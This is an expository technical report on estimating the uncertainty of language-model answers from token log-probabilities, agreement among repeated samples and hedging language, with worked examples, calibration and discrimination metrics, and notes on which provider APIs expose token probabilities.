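# Labelling language-model answers as low, medium or high uncertainty from surface cues

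## What a language model's output can reveal about its uncertainty

A language model writes text piece by piece, picking each piece according to probabilities that it computes from everything written so far. A wrong answer often reads exactly like a right one, so developers sometimes attach a rough tag of low, medium or high uncertainty to each answer and use it to decide whether to show, check or withhold the answer. They can choose the tag from three cues that do not require access to the model's inner workings: the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, the differences among its answers when it is given the same prompt again, and the presence of a hedge such as "might" or "I think". Using any of these cues takes little effort compared with having a person verify every answer.

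Labelling an answer's uncertainty has practical uses. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, recall a New York lawyer who filed case citations that ChatGPT had made up. They argue that with a usable uncertainty score, a system could decline to answer or pass risky output to a person. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that a model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer gives false assurance, which might leave the answer unquestioned.

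In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) tested a version of this practice on medical systematic reviews, which can require sorting thousands of abstracts to decide which papers to read in full. They had GPT-5.4-mini screen 6,932 records from eight reviews of drug classes. The model had to report low, medium or high confidence with each decision, and a program searched its written reason for ten hedges, including "unclear", "borderline" and "hard to say". If the reason contained a hedge or the reported confidence was below high, the record went back to the model with scores from a separate classifier and a request to reconsider. This happened to 22.2% of records, and the model changed none of its decisions.

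Rahgozar and Mortezaagha's conclusion that current models cannot sort out their own doubtful cases seems too strong. The zero shows that asking the same model again was useless, but not whether the flagged records held more mistakes than the rest, which is what someone with limited time for checking would want to know.

A low, medium or high uncertainty label covers the whole answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares interfaces that mark uncertainty for the full output, for each reasoning step or for each token, to see how people check what they read. In this report, the *response* is the labelled answer, and a *sample* is any further answer drawn from the same model for the same prompt, for comparison.

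### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A program then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next token. This random drawing is called *sampling*, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers.

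A setting called *temperature*, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose only two tokens are in play, with probabilities 0.80 and 0.20 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06; at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches 0 the most probable token wins every time, and repeated answers come out the same or nearly so. Ten identical samples at temperature 0 therefore say almost nothing about doubt, and a figure for agreement among samples means little unless the temperature comes with it. (Rahgozar and Mortezaagha ran their screener at 0, so repeating the prompt would not have helped them.)

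An invented example can carry all three cues. Someone asks a model for a composer's birth year, and the response is "It was probably 1874." The model gave its tokens these probabilities:

| Token | It | was | probably | 1874 | . |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The example treats the year as one token, though a real model might split it into two. Each probability is conditional on the preceding text, so 0.55 is the probability of "1874" given the question and the words "It was probably". Ten samples for the same question give 1874 six times, 1875 three times and 1876 once. The example does not specify the true year.

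The three cues have different requirements. Token probabilities require only one response, but the provider must return them. Variation among samples can be measured from text alone, but requires running the model several more times. Hedges can be identified from the text of a single response. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies hedges as "linguistic verbalization", separate from "numeric verbalization", which means asking the model directly for a probability. Numeric verbalization is an alternative to the three cues.

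Token probabilities are no longer always available, which limits their use as a cue. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, lists temperature and token log-probabilities among the parameters to remove whenever the model reasons before it answers. Reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the probability cue is unavailable for those two models. It can be turned off in smaller models in the family, such as GPT-6 Luna. In an earlier thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used log-probabilities as a confidence score for answers built on retrieved documents reported losing them after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini.

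Developers are also losing control over temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. A developer can still draw ten samples from it, but cannot raise the temperature to get more varied answers or match the setting used in an older experiment. That leaves hedging words as the only cue that developers can get in the same way from every model.

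### What "uncertainty" refers to

Beigi, Wang and colleagues (2024) complain in *Rethinking the Uncertainty* that researchers use "uncertainty", "confidence" and "reliability" interchangeably, although the words mean different things. The composer example shows why the distinction matters when labelling answers.

Uncertainty can mean the spread of possible answers to a question. The ten samples contain three different years, and that spread depends on the question and the model, not on which year the response named. Uncertainty can also mean doubt about a particular response. If the response had been "1876", only one of the ten samples would have supported it, far fewer than support the actual response, but the spread would have been the same.

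In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) define uncertainty, U(x), as a function of the input x alone, and confidence, C(x, s), as a function of the input and one answer s. They compare uncertainty to the variance of a bell curve, and confidence to the distance of one prediction from the mean. In their question-answering experiments, confidence was the better guide to whether a given response was right. Tao and colleagues left repeated-sampling methods out of their comparison partly because such methods describe the question and not the output at hand. This objection is fair against measures of pure spread, but weaker against a count of how many samples match the response, because that count describes the response.

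The remaining meaning of uncertainty is the chance that the response is wrong, which no amount of sampling can determine. If most sources had misprinted the composer's birth year, a model could give the wrong year in every sample, with a probability near 1 and no hedge. Beigi and colleagues give harder cases, questions with no known answer or no definite one, such as how many planets the universe contains or exactly how much a watermelon weighs. Models may answer these with confidence too.

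### Missing knowledge and several good answers

Even a correct reading of the spread does not show where it comes from. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) describes the two standard sources. *Aleatoric* uncertainty arises when a question has several valid answers, which further training would not change. *Epistemic* uncertainty arises when the model has seen too little relevant data to settle on an answer, and more data could in principle reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that should lower a reader's trust.

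A low probability on a token can mean that the model doesn't know a fact, or that it could have continued in several acceptable ways. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) shows this difference on single tokens. Suppose a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland, with a probability of 5% on "Finland". The low probability is a warning sign because only "Sweden" is correct. If the model instead writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" with 5% on "lakes", the other 95% may be on "landscapes", "cities" and "people", which cast no doubt on the claim about lakes. Both kinds of uncertainty can occur in one short answer. If a model gives someone's birth year as "It was probably 1874", a probability of 55% on the year resembles the Finland case, since a person has only one birth year. A probability of 40% on "probably"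 is more like the lakes case, because the model could have given the year directly or written "around" instead.

The same thing happens to whole answers. If a question has N equally good answers and the model has learned all of them, each gets a probability of about 1/N. For example, if a user asks for an animal that lives in the desert and five correct answers are equally likely, each has a probability of only 0.2. Repeated samples will also differ, even though each answer is correct.

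*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested how much damage this does, using 539 question triplets. Each triplet holds the topic fixed across three versions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several, and one too vague to answer without a follow-up question. For instance, an original question about the two main factions in the English Civil War became a request to name either of them. The experiment ran 16 uncertainty methods on five models and scored how well each method ranked good answers above bad ones, with 0 for random order and 1 for ideal. Perplexity, a rescaling of the average token log-probability, scored 0.556 on the single-answer questions and 0.372 on those with several good answers. A measure of consistency among samples fell from 0.511 to 0.386.

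Vague questions also hurt performance, but in the opposite way. Models hardly ever asked for clarification. They chose one reading and answered it consistently, so the uncertainty scores were lower than for plain wrong answers. With vague questions mixed with single-answer ones, perplexity scored 0.415 and consistency 0.358. Averaged over the models, all 16 methods performed worse both with vague questions and with questions that had several valid answers, though for two of the five models some methods did slightly better on the latter. The questions were short, factual and in English, so they resemble the composer example much more than a request for an essay or a summary.

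Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between the two sources of uncertainty a modelling convention, not a property of the data, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the chosen model and inputs. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model asked in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl could defensibly answer 2017 or 2018, because the game was played in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. If the prompt asks for the calendar year of the game, only 2018 is correct. How precisely the prompt specifies its answer therefore matters a good deal for labelling.

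Surface cues alone do not separate the two sources of uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues got their best results with small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, which most users cannot access. They also tried a method that uses only the model's output probabilities. They put a candidate answer before the prompt and checked whether the model copied it, assuming that copying indicates a question with one right answer. This method beat a simple threshold on the spread of next-token probabilities for LLaMA models, but it failed for Pythia models, which tended to repeat the preceding text whatever it was.

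### Judging a cue against the model or against the truth

A researcher can test a cue against either the truth or the model's own confidence. Testing against the truth means checking whether responses with more hedges or lower probabilities are wrong more often. Testing against the model's confidence means checking whether hedges appear when the model's other answers to the same question vary, regardless of which answers are correct.

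*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factual calibration, where a model's wording matches its accuracy, from faithful calibration, where the wording matches the model's own confidence. It measures faithful calibration claim by claim. For example, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" makes two claims and hedges only the second. A judge model rates how decisively each claim is worded, from 0 to 1. The model under test then answers the same question 20 more times, and the share of answers that support a claim is used as an estimate of the model's confidence in it. The closer the two numbers are, the more faithful the wording. If all 20 answers say Obama was born in 1961, "possibly" understates the model's confidence, even though the date is correct.

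A model's wording can be judged against its confidence or against whether its answer is correct, and the two judgements differ most when the model is confidently wrong. For example, a model might write "It was 1874" without a hedge, and give the same year in every sample, when the true year is 1876. The unhedged wording matches the model's confidence perfectly but is as misleading as it could be about whether the answer is correct.

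Two large studies can seem to contradict each other on hedging, but both can be right because they compare hedges with different targets. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark and found that hedging language, scored by a separate judge model, tracked which answers were correct better than token probabilities or self-reported numbers did. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets and found that models largely fail to match their hedges to their own confidence. The studies also differ in models, prompts and tasks, so the difference in target may not explain all of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues also found that techniques meant to improve factual calibration (matching correctness) could worsen faithful calibration (matching the model's own confidence), which would be odd if the two targets were nearly the same.

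In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) averaged a model's estimated confidence over the sentences containing each hedge, separately for each task. For GPT-5-Nano, these averages rose with accuracy across tasks (correlation 0.62) but fell as the match between hedges and confidence improved (−0.40). For the small open model Qwen3-0.6B, both correlations were positive (0.70 and 0.68). High accuracy therefore does not predict a good match between hedges and confidence, and the relation between the two varies by model.

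Nobody observes a model's confidence directly. Both of these hedging studies estimate it from agreement among samples, which is itself one of the three cues. Testing hedges this way therefore tests one cue against another, and testing sample variation this way would be circular. For a label that decides which answers a person should check, the cues need to track whether the answers are true. Faithfulness to the model's confidence matters more where a reader takes the wording itself as the signal.

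### Calibration and discrimination

Testing how well a cue predicts correctness requires a *checked set*, a collection of responses already known to be right or wrong. A score can perform well on this set in two separate ways.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a system gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8 and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level; if 60 are right, it is overconfident by 0.2. Tao and colleagues measure uncertainty as a number u from 0 to 1, so perfect calibration means that an answer with uncertainty u is right with probability 1 − u, for every u. Ahdritz and colleagues note that raw token probabilities come close to this on multiple-choice questions, at least before fine-tuning. When the model gives option A a probability of 30%, A is correct about 30% of the time.

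*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, condenses the mismatch into one number. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where bin m holds n_m of the n answers. Take 100 answers. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 48 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.10. Forty have confidence 0.5, and 18 are right, an accuracy of 0.45 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Perfect calibration would give 0.

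*Discrimination* is a score's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever scale it uses. A score that gives every right answer 0.02 and every wrong answer 0.01 discriminates perfectly, even though 0.02 is far too low as the probability that those answers are right.

The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. For example, if three right answers have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two wrong answers have 0.4 and 0.7, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the lower uncertainty in every pair except 0.5 and 0.4, so the AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A label with only three values produces many ties.

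Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking of errors, or the reverse. A system that is right 70% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.7 to every answer has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence matches its accuracy on average but doesn't help a user choose which answers to check. Tao and colleagues saw a milder form of this in real models, where well-calibrated models did not necessarily rank their errors well. More accurate models did not always give more reliable uncertainty scores either. GPT-4.1 answered well but was poorly calibrated, while Qwen3-235B-A22B was less accurate but gave more reliable uncertainty scores.

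For a three-level label, cues should first be judged by how well they rank answers. Lin and colleagues argue that a score must order answers informatively before overconfidence becomes a problem to solve, and a badly scaled score that ranks well can still be recalibrated afterwards. Calibration also can't be tested directly on the raw cues, because an average of log-probabilities is zero or negative and a hedge is a word. AUROC can be computed for any cue whose values have an order, but ECE requires first converting those values into probabilities of being right.

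## Average token log-probability

A response of n tokens, y_1 to y_n, comes with n probabilities, each conditional on the prompt x and on the tokens before it. The average token log-probability is the mean of their natural logarithms:

ℓ = (1/n) × Σ_i log p(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_(i−1)).

The value is 0 if every token had a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as the tokens become less probable. In the composer example, the five tokens of "It was probably 1874." have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.98. Their logarithms add up to −1.691, so the average is −0.338. The exponential of this average is the geometric mean of the five probabilities, a number between 0 and 1 that is 0.71 here. Tao and colleagues subtract that number from 1 to get an uncertainty score, which would be 0.29 for this response.

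Before it is divided by n, the sum is the logarithm of the joint probability, which is the chance that the model would write exactly this response. In the example, this probability is 0.18. Joint probability shrinks with every token, even when the model is equally sure at every step. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token response has a joint probability of 0.59 and a fifty-token response has one of 0.005. A cut point on joint probability would therefore sort responses largely by length, and dividing by n prevents this.

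*Perplexity* is exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the average log-probability. For the example it is 1.40, as if the model had picked each token from 1.4 equally likely candidates. Perplexity rises whenever the average log-probability falls, so the two rank responses identically and have the same AUROC.

Dividing by length also makes a doubtful token count for less when the other tokens are easy. If the year appears in a twenty-token sentence whose other tokens all have probability 0.98, the exponential of the average log-probability rises to 0.95, even though the year's own probability is still 0.55.

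### What the average measures

If the model had left out "probably" and written "It was 1874.", with the other tokens' probabilities unchanged, the exponential of the average would have risen from 0.71 to 0.82, although the response would have given the same year with the same probability. If the model had instead included "probably" and assigned it a probability of 0.99, the figure would have been 0.85, higher than with no hedge. The average therefore reflects how predictable the hedge was, regardless of what the hedge means.

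Each probability applies to the choice of the next token, not to whether a claim is true, as in the "Sweden has beautiful lakes" example from Ahdritz and colleagues. For a model trained only to predict text, the probability is an estimate of how likely that token is to come next in text like its training data.

Ahdritz and colleagues also compared LLaMA 7B and 30B on a Wikipedia passage about Robert Oppenheimer. The models' uncertainty differed most at tokens that the facts largely determined, such as the name of his doctoral supervisor. A reader would want to check those tokens, but an average log-probability gives them the same weight as commas.

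A related problem is that a model can word the same answer in different ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording has its own token probabilities, and it is unclear how to convert them into a confidence that the capital is Paris. Multiple-choice tests mostly avoid this problem because the whole answer is a single letter.

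Even single-word synonyms, such as "TV" and "television", can split probability between them. Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, tried to correct for this. At each step they added up the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings and of tokens that match the start of the text that followed. They then multiplied these sums across the response.

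Pooling raised AUROC over the raw joint probability in all 18 combinations of six models and three question-answering datasets, by between 0.011 and 0.057. Raw probability already scored between 0.861 and 0.891 on TriviaQA, so splitting probability among synonyms seems to be a fairly small problem for short factual answers. Pooling needs the model's internal token representations, which providers of closed models typically withhold.

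### Lowest probability, entropy and content tokens

A developer can use the lowest token probability in the response instead of the average. This prevents dilution, since one low-probability token is enough to flag a long answer. But it can pick the wrong token: in the composer example, the lowest probability is 0.40, on "probably", so the year doesn't affect the score.

*Entropy* takes in the tokens that the model did not choose. At each position it is

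H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v),

where v runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the year 1874 has 0.55 and all the remaining 0.45 is on 1875. The entropy is then 0.69. If the remaining 0.45 is spread evenly over 45 other years, the entropy is 2.40. The chosen token has the same probability in both cases, but in the first the model has narrowed the answer to two neighbouring years. As with log-probabilities, a developer can average entropy over the response or take its highest value.

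Another option is to average over content tokens only, leaving out hedges, punctuation and words such as "it" and "was". In the composer example, only the year remains, with probability 0.55, which is the most sensible single number for this response. Deciding what counts as content is easy for a birth year but much harder for a paragraph of explanation.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested uncertainty scores based on the average token and the worst token, using both log-probability and entropy, on eight general models. They correlated each score with answer quality, measured by similarity in meaning to a reference answer, so a useful score should give a strongly negative correlation. On two question-answering datasets, the correlations for the average ranged from −0.283 to +0.265, which means that for some models higher uncertainty went with slightly better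 answers. The average did at least marginally better than the worst token in 14 of the 16 pairings of model and dataset.

These results are discouraging, but similarity to a reference is a crude measure of correctness for long answers. One of the two datasets consists of open-ended explanations, and many good answers would differ from the reference. Huang and colleagues also used only 100 questions per dataset for the closed models. Short answers that a judge can mark right or wrong give a better test.

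### Confidence at the first answer token

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, ran such a test on the simplest variant, which looks only at the token where the answer begins. Their reasoning is that a model asked who wrote *Hamlet* often commits itself to a name with its first answer token, so any doubt should already be visible there. The model writes one response by taking the most probable token at every step. A program skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content, takes the 100 most probable candidates at that position and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. First-token confidence is then

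φ = 1 − H / log 100,

where H is the entropy of those candidates. It is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. With the two distributions for the composer's birth year above, φ would be 0.85 when only 1875 competes and 0.48 when 45 other years do.

Gabriel and Wang tested Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, all instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA without looking anything up, and a larger Qwen model judged the answers. For comparison, they drew ten samples per question at temperature 0.7 and computed the share that agreed with the original response. They measured agreement both by exact wording, after tidying up the text, and by meaning, using a separate model to group answers that implied each other. They also asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100.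 The table gives the average AUROC over the three models.

| Score | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in full wording | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Agreement in first word | 0.802 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence requires one response, while the agreement scores require eleven. Agreement in meaning also requires grouping the answers. First-token confidence ranked first in five of the six pairings of model and dataset, and in the sixth it trailed stated confidence by 0.002.

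First-token confidence has only a small lead over agreement in meaning. When Gabriel and Wang redrew the questions at random to test this lead, it was statistically significant in only three of the six pairings, and they describe the two methods as matching. The two scores have an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them added 0.021 to the AUROC of first-token confidence alone. For short factual questions, then, ten further samples seem to add little to what the first answer token already provides.

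Gabriel and Wang did not test the average token log-probability, so their results do not show that the first token works better. They also kept the number of candidates at 100, used a judge from the same family as one of the tested models, and asked questions only in English. On TriviaQA, first-token confidence was still slightly lower for longer answers from Llama and Mistral after they controlled for correctness (correlations of about −0.18). The score also cannot detect a false answer to which the model gives a high probability.

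The method also depends on where the answer starts. As Gabriel and Wang describe it, the skipping rule would apparently stop at "It" in "It was probably 1874." and measure the choice of opening word rather than of the year. Developers using the method should prompt for the bare answer or write a rule that finds the year.

### How post-training changes token probabilities

Developers first train a *base model* to predict text. They then train it further to follow instructions, suit human preferences or solve problems. This second stage, called *post-training*, changes what a token probability means, and almost every model the public uses has gone through it.

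Nakkiran and colleagues give a good reason to expect base models to be calibrated. If a model were 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence on those questions would improve its predictions of the training text. Training should therefore correct the overconfidence if the correction is easy to learn.

Post-training often rewards correct answers, which can make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose the model gives 1874 a probability of 0.55, 1875 a probability of 0.30 and 1876 a probability of 0.15. It is right 41.5% of the time if it samples its answer from those probabilities, but 55% of the time if it always answers 1874. The reward therefore pushes the probability of 1874 towards 1, although that answer still has only a 0.55 chance of being right. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes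 the process as shifting probability among outputs the base model would already produce, because a penalty keeps the new model close to the base model.

The early evidence fits this account. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI reported that post-training hurt GPT-4's calibration even where accuracy improved. Tests on newer models have repeated the result. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probabilities of the four answer letters.

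Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised the expected calibration error from 0.062 to 0.193. Putting the question in the chat format that users normally see raised the calibration error further, to 0.220. The increase varied widely between models. In chat format, calibration error rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma model.

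Tao and colleagues seem to contradict this. They compared base and post-trained Qwen3 models on a harder multiple-choice test and concluded that post-training improved both calibration and the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. For token probabilities, however, their full results support only the second half of that conclusion:

| Qwen3 model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | AUROC, base | AUROC, post-trained |
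| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 0.546 | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.570 |
| 1.7B | 0.435 | 0.539 | 0.560 | 0.616 |
| 4B | 0.324 | 0.418 | 0.573 | 0.654 |
| 8B | 0.310 | 0.363 | 0.565 | 0.572 |
| 14B | 0.270 | 0.292 | 0.595 | 0.700 |
| 30B-A3B | 0.253 | 0.269 | 0.558 | 0.733 |

Calibration error rose in all six pairs, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues would predict. AUROC rose in five of them, and by a lot in the largest model. So the two studies mostly agree about calibration, and the gain Tao and colleagues found is in ranking.

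The ranking result needs some caution because the gain might come partly from tidier responses. Tao and colleagues averaged log-probability over the whole response, and their prompt asked for a short explanation and a stated confidence along with the answer letter. They also dropped responses that did not follow the required format, and base models may produce such responses more often.

If it holds up, it helps with a three-level label, which depends mainly on ranking. But a cut point chosen on a base model will still not carry over to its post-trained version. The wording of the prompt may also matter more after post-training. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the base version to paraphrases of the same question.

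### Answers that follow a reasoning trace

Many current models write a long *reasoning trace* before they answer, so the average can cover the answer alone or include the trace. Averaging over the answer alone can miss uncertainty in the trace, because the answer's token probabilities are conditional on the trace. If the trace switches between 1874 and 1875 and ends with "so it must be 1874", the model may then write "1874" in its answer with a probability near 1. Averaging over the trace includes the earlier uncertainty, but also thousands of tokens that have little to do with the answer.

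Reasoning seems to make token probabilities a better cue to uncertainty. Tao and colleagues found that switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode improved both AUROC and calibration error at all eight model sizes. For the 8B model, AUROC rose from 0.572 to 0.785 and calibration error fell from 0.363 to 0.072. Part of the fall in calibration error comes from the model's accuracy rising from 59% to 84%, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the rise in AUROC as easily.

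Which part of the trace to use depends on how developers trained the model. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same mathematics problems in three ways. One version imitated correct traces from a larger model. Another wrote its own traces and learned from the larger model's token-by-token guidance, a method called *on-policy distillation*. The third used *reinforcement learning*, with a reward for correct final answers. The confidence score, which is related to entropy, measures how peaked the probabilities of the top candidates are at each token.

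Li and colleagues tested the average over the whole trace by drawing many traces per problem, keeping the most confident 10% and taking the most common answer among them. Compared with ordinary voting, this raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the reinforcement-learning version, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for the imitation version and from 58.5% to 53.5% for the distilled one.

Averaging over all tokens can mix useful stretches with misleading ones. In the reinforcement-learning version, confidence was uninformative at first and became reliable once the approach was set. In the distilled version, early confidence was useful, but later confidence could be higher for wrong traces than for right ones. Using only the reliable stretch raised the reinforcement-learning version to 63.5%, but the other two versions still scored below ordinary voting.

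The first-token method also does not carry over directly to models that reason before answering, because the first token after the prompt begins the reasoning. Li and colleagues used first-token confidence to predict which problems each model would solve. The AUROC averaged 0.644 for the distilled version and 0.320 for the reinforcement-learning version, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. All of these results come from one small model and from mathematics, so the particular stretches are unlikely to transfer. A safer procedure is to compute separate averages for the trace and the answer, then choose between them using a checked set from the same model.

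### Which models return token probabilities

Providers of most commercial reasoning models return no token probabilities for the reasoning trace, and often none for the answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 models return them only with reasoning off, a setting that OpenAI allowed only for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as of late November 2026. A developer who wants to use this cue with GPT-6 therefore has to give up the most capable model in the family and the benefit of reasoning.

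According to OpenAI's API reference, a developer asks for token probabilities by adding a field called "message.output_text.logprobs" to the request. Users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, and every model returned the probability of each chosen token. Requests for two or more alternative tokens caused server errors on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, though a later test of GPT-5.4 succeeded with 20 alternatives.

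The average and lowest-probability variants need log-probabilities only for the chosen tokens, but the entropy and first-token-confidence variants also need them for the alternatives. Gabriel and Wang used 100 alternatives, and it is unknown whether their results would hold with only 20.

Fixed output formats can also make token probabilities unavailable. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a forum post from January 2026, a developer using these probabilities as a confidence signal for classification found that the list came back empty whenever the model had to answer in a set JSON structure.

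The evidence for other providers is older. Tao and colleagues obtained token probabilities in 2025 for Google's Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models and for xAI's Grok 2 and 3. They report no token-probability scores for Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, and they found that DeepSeek's models did not provide valid ones. Access can also depend on the interface. According to a reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, Gemini did not yet support log-probabilities through the interface that imitates OpenAI's. Developers who run an open-weight model on their own machines avoid these restrictions and can read the full set of probabilities at every token, including those in the reasoning trace.

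## Variation among repeated answers

When a provider returns only text, a developer can still look for uncertainty by giving the model the same prompt several times and measuring how much the answers differ. *Completion variance* is the name for any such measure. Lin and colleagues divide the procedure into three steps: draw m samples, score how similar each pair of answers is, and reduce those scores to one number.

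The response being labelled is usually generated separately from the samples. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), each model wrote a "best guess" at temperature 0.1, which was graded right or wrong, and ten samples at temperature 1.0, which were used to compute the uncertainty score. A developer with ten samples can measure how well they support the response by comparing each one with it, which takes ten comparisons. Comparing all the samples with one another takes 45 comparisons and measures only how much the answers vary.

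### Measures for short answers

The simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of samples that give the same answer as the response. For a response y and samples s_1 to s_m it is

A = (1/m) × Σ_j 1[s_j = y],

where the bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the composer example, six of the ten samples give 1874, so A is 0.6. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, call this the exact match rate and consider it useful for questions with one closed-form answer. Some researchers count agreement with the most common answer among the samples instead. That share is never lower than the agreement rate, and it describes the response only if the response gave the most common answer.

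For numerical answers, a developer can compute the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. The ten years have a mean of 1874.5 and a variance of 0.45.

*Average pairwise similarity* is the mean similarity over all pairs of samples. For example, ten samples form 45 pairs. If a pair scores 1 when both samples give the same year and 0 otherwise, and 18 pairs match, the average is 0.40.

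The remaining measure is entropy over groups of samples that give the same answer. It uses the same formula as token entropy, with each group's share of the samples in place of a token's probability. The shares here are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Entropy ranges from 0, when all the samples agree, to log m, when all m samples differ. For ten samples, the maximum is 2.30 nats.

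Now suppose that the four dissenting samples all say 1784, with two digits swapped.

| Measure | 1874 ×6, 1875 ×3, 1876 ×1 | 1874 ×6, 1784 ×4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Variance | 0.45 | 1,944 |
| Average pairwise similarity | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The agreement rate stays the same because four samples still disagree with the response. Variance rises more than four-thousandfold, indicating more uncertainty. Entropy and pairwise similarity indicate slightly less uncertainty because those four samples now agree with one another.

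Raw variance depends on the scale of the answer, so the same cut point won't work for birth years, prices and populations. Converting years to months multiplies the variance by 144. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean doesn't help much with dates, since 44 years is only 2.4% of 1838. A tolerance that counts any year within one of the response as agreement works better. The agreement rate is then 0.9 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, which matches how most readers would judge the two sets of answers.

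### Grouping answers by meaning

Years are easy to match, but two sentences can give the same answer in different words. Two methods from 2023 deal with this. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales) checks a response against further samples and treats poor support as a sign that the model made something up. *Semantic entropy* (Kuhn and colleagues), which Farquhar and colleagues developed further in *Nature* in 2024, groups samples by meaning before computing entropy. The original version weights each group by token probabilities. A discrete version counts the samples in each group, as in the composer example, so it needs only text.

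The grouping usually relies on a *natural language inference* classifier, a small model that takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. The test has to run in both directions because "born in June 1874" implies "born in 1874", but not the reverse.

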